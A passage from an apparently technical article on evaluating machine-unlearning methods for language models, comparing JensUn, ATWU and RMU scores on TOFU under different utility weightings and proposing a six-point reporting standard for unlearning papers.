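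A single score can still be used to pick a winner, because its formula sets how much weight utility gets. Yüce and colleagues' score subtracts the percentage lost on the retain set from the percentage forgotten, so it weights the two equally. On TOFU, JensUn forgot 98.0% and lost 9.6%. Yüce and colleagues' own method, ATWU, which concentrates unlearning on the words that carry the unwanted information, forgot 95.2% and lost 3.5%. RMU forgot 87.2% and lost 1.3%. Among these three methods, those that forgot more also lost more on the retain set, so the winner depends on the weight given to retain-set losses.

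| Weight on retain-set loss | JensUn | ATWU | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95.6 | 94.3 | 86.9 |
| 1 (published) | 88.3 | 91.7 | 85.9 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |

ATWU wins at any weight between about 0.5 and 3.6. That wide range may cover most users' priorities, but a hospital using a model to answer medical questions might care far more about lost knowledge, and a company removing weapon instructions might care far less. The results come from single runs, so a lead of a few points is uncertain.

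Yüce and colleagues describe RMU as the runner-up on TOFU, although JensUn scored higher. They presumably discounted JensUn because its writing had become very repetitive, and a judge preferred its answers to the original model's in only 11% of comparisons. That is sensible, but it applies a utility threshold that is not part of the score.

Averaging over every threshold would still involve a value judgement, because it gives a model that keeps 40% of its utility the same weight as one that keeps 99%. The SemEval contest's winner changed when the pass mark rose from 75% to 90%, and an average would have hidden that.

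### A reporting standard

Each of these remedies leaves some choices open, but together they suggest a short list of what a paper should report:

1. The rule, fixed in advance. Before the final tests, authors should write down the stopping rule, the reference model, the utility threshold and the metrics they will use for tuning. They should also say whether the aim is removal or imitation.
2. The whole path. Authors should publish the forgetting and utility scores of every saved checkpoint, including the ones they rejected. If they mix weights, they should give α and the scores from before mixing.
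3. Equal tuning budgets. Every method, including the baselines, should get the same number of trials, counting settings, checkpoints and mixing strengths. The full list of settings belongs in the paper, along with any extra models or data that a method needs.
4. Several seeds. Gradient difference's 0.098, with scores about three times as high at the neighbouring settings, shows how misleading one run can be. Authors should report each seed separately as well as the average.
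5. Several thresholds. A table could show the best forgetting score with at least 99%, 95%, 90% and 75% of the original utility, after subtracting whatever a model could score by guessing. If the winner changes, the paper should say where.
6. The untouched original model. It should appear in every table and plot, tested with the same code as the others. It shows how much each method has changed, and a combined score that ranks it above most unlearned models may be rewarding methods for doing very little.
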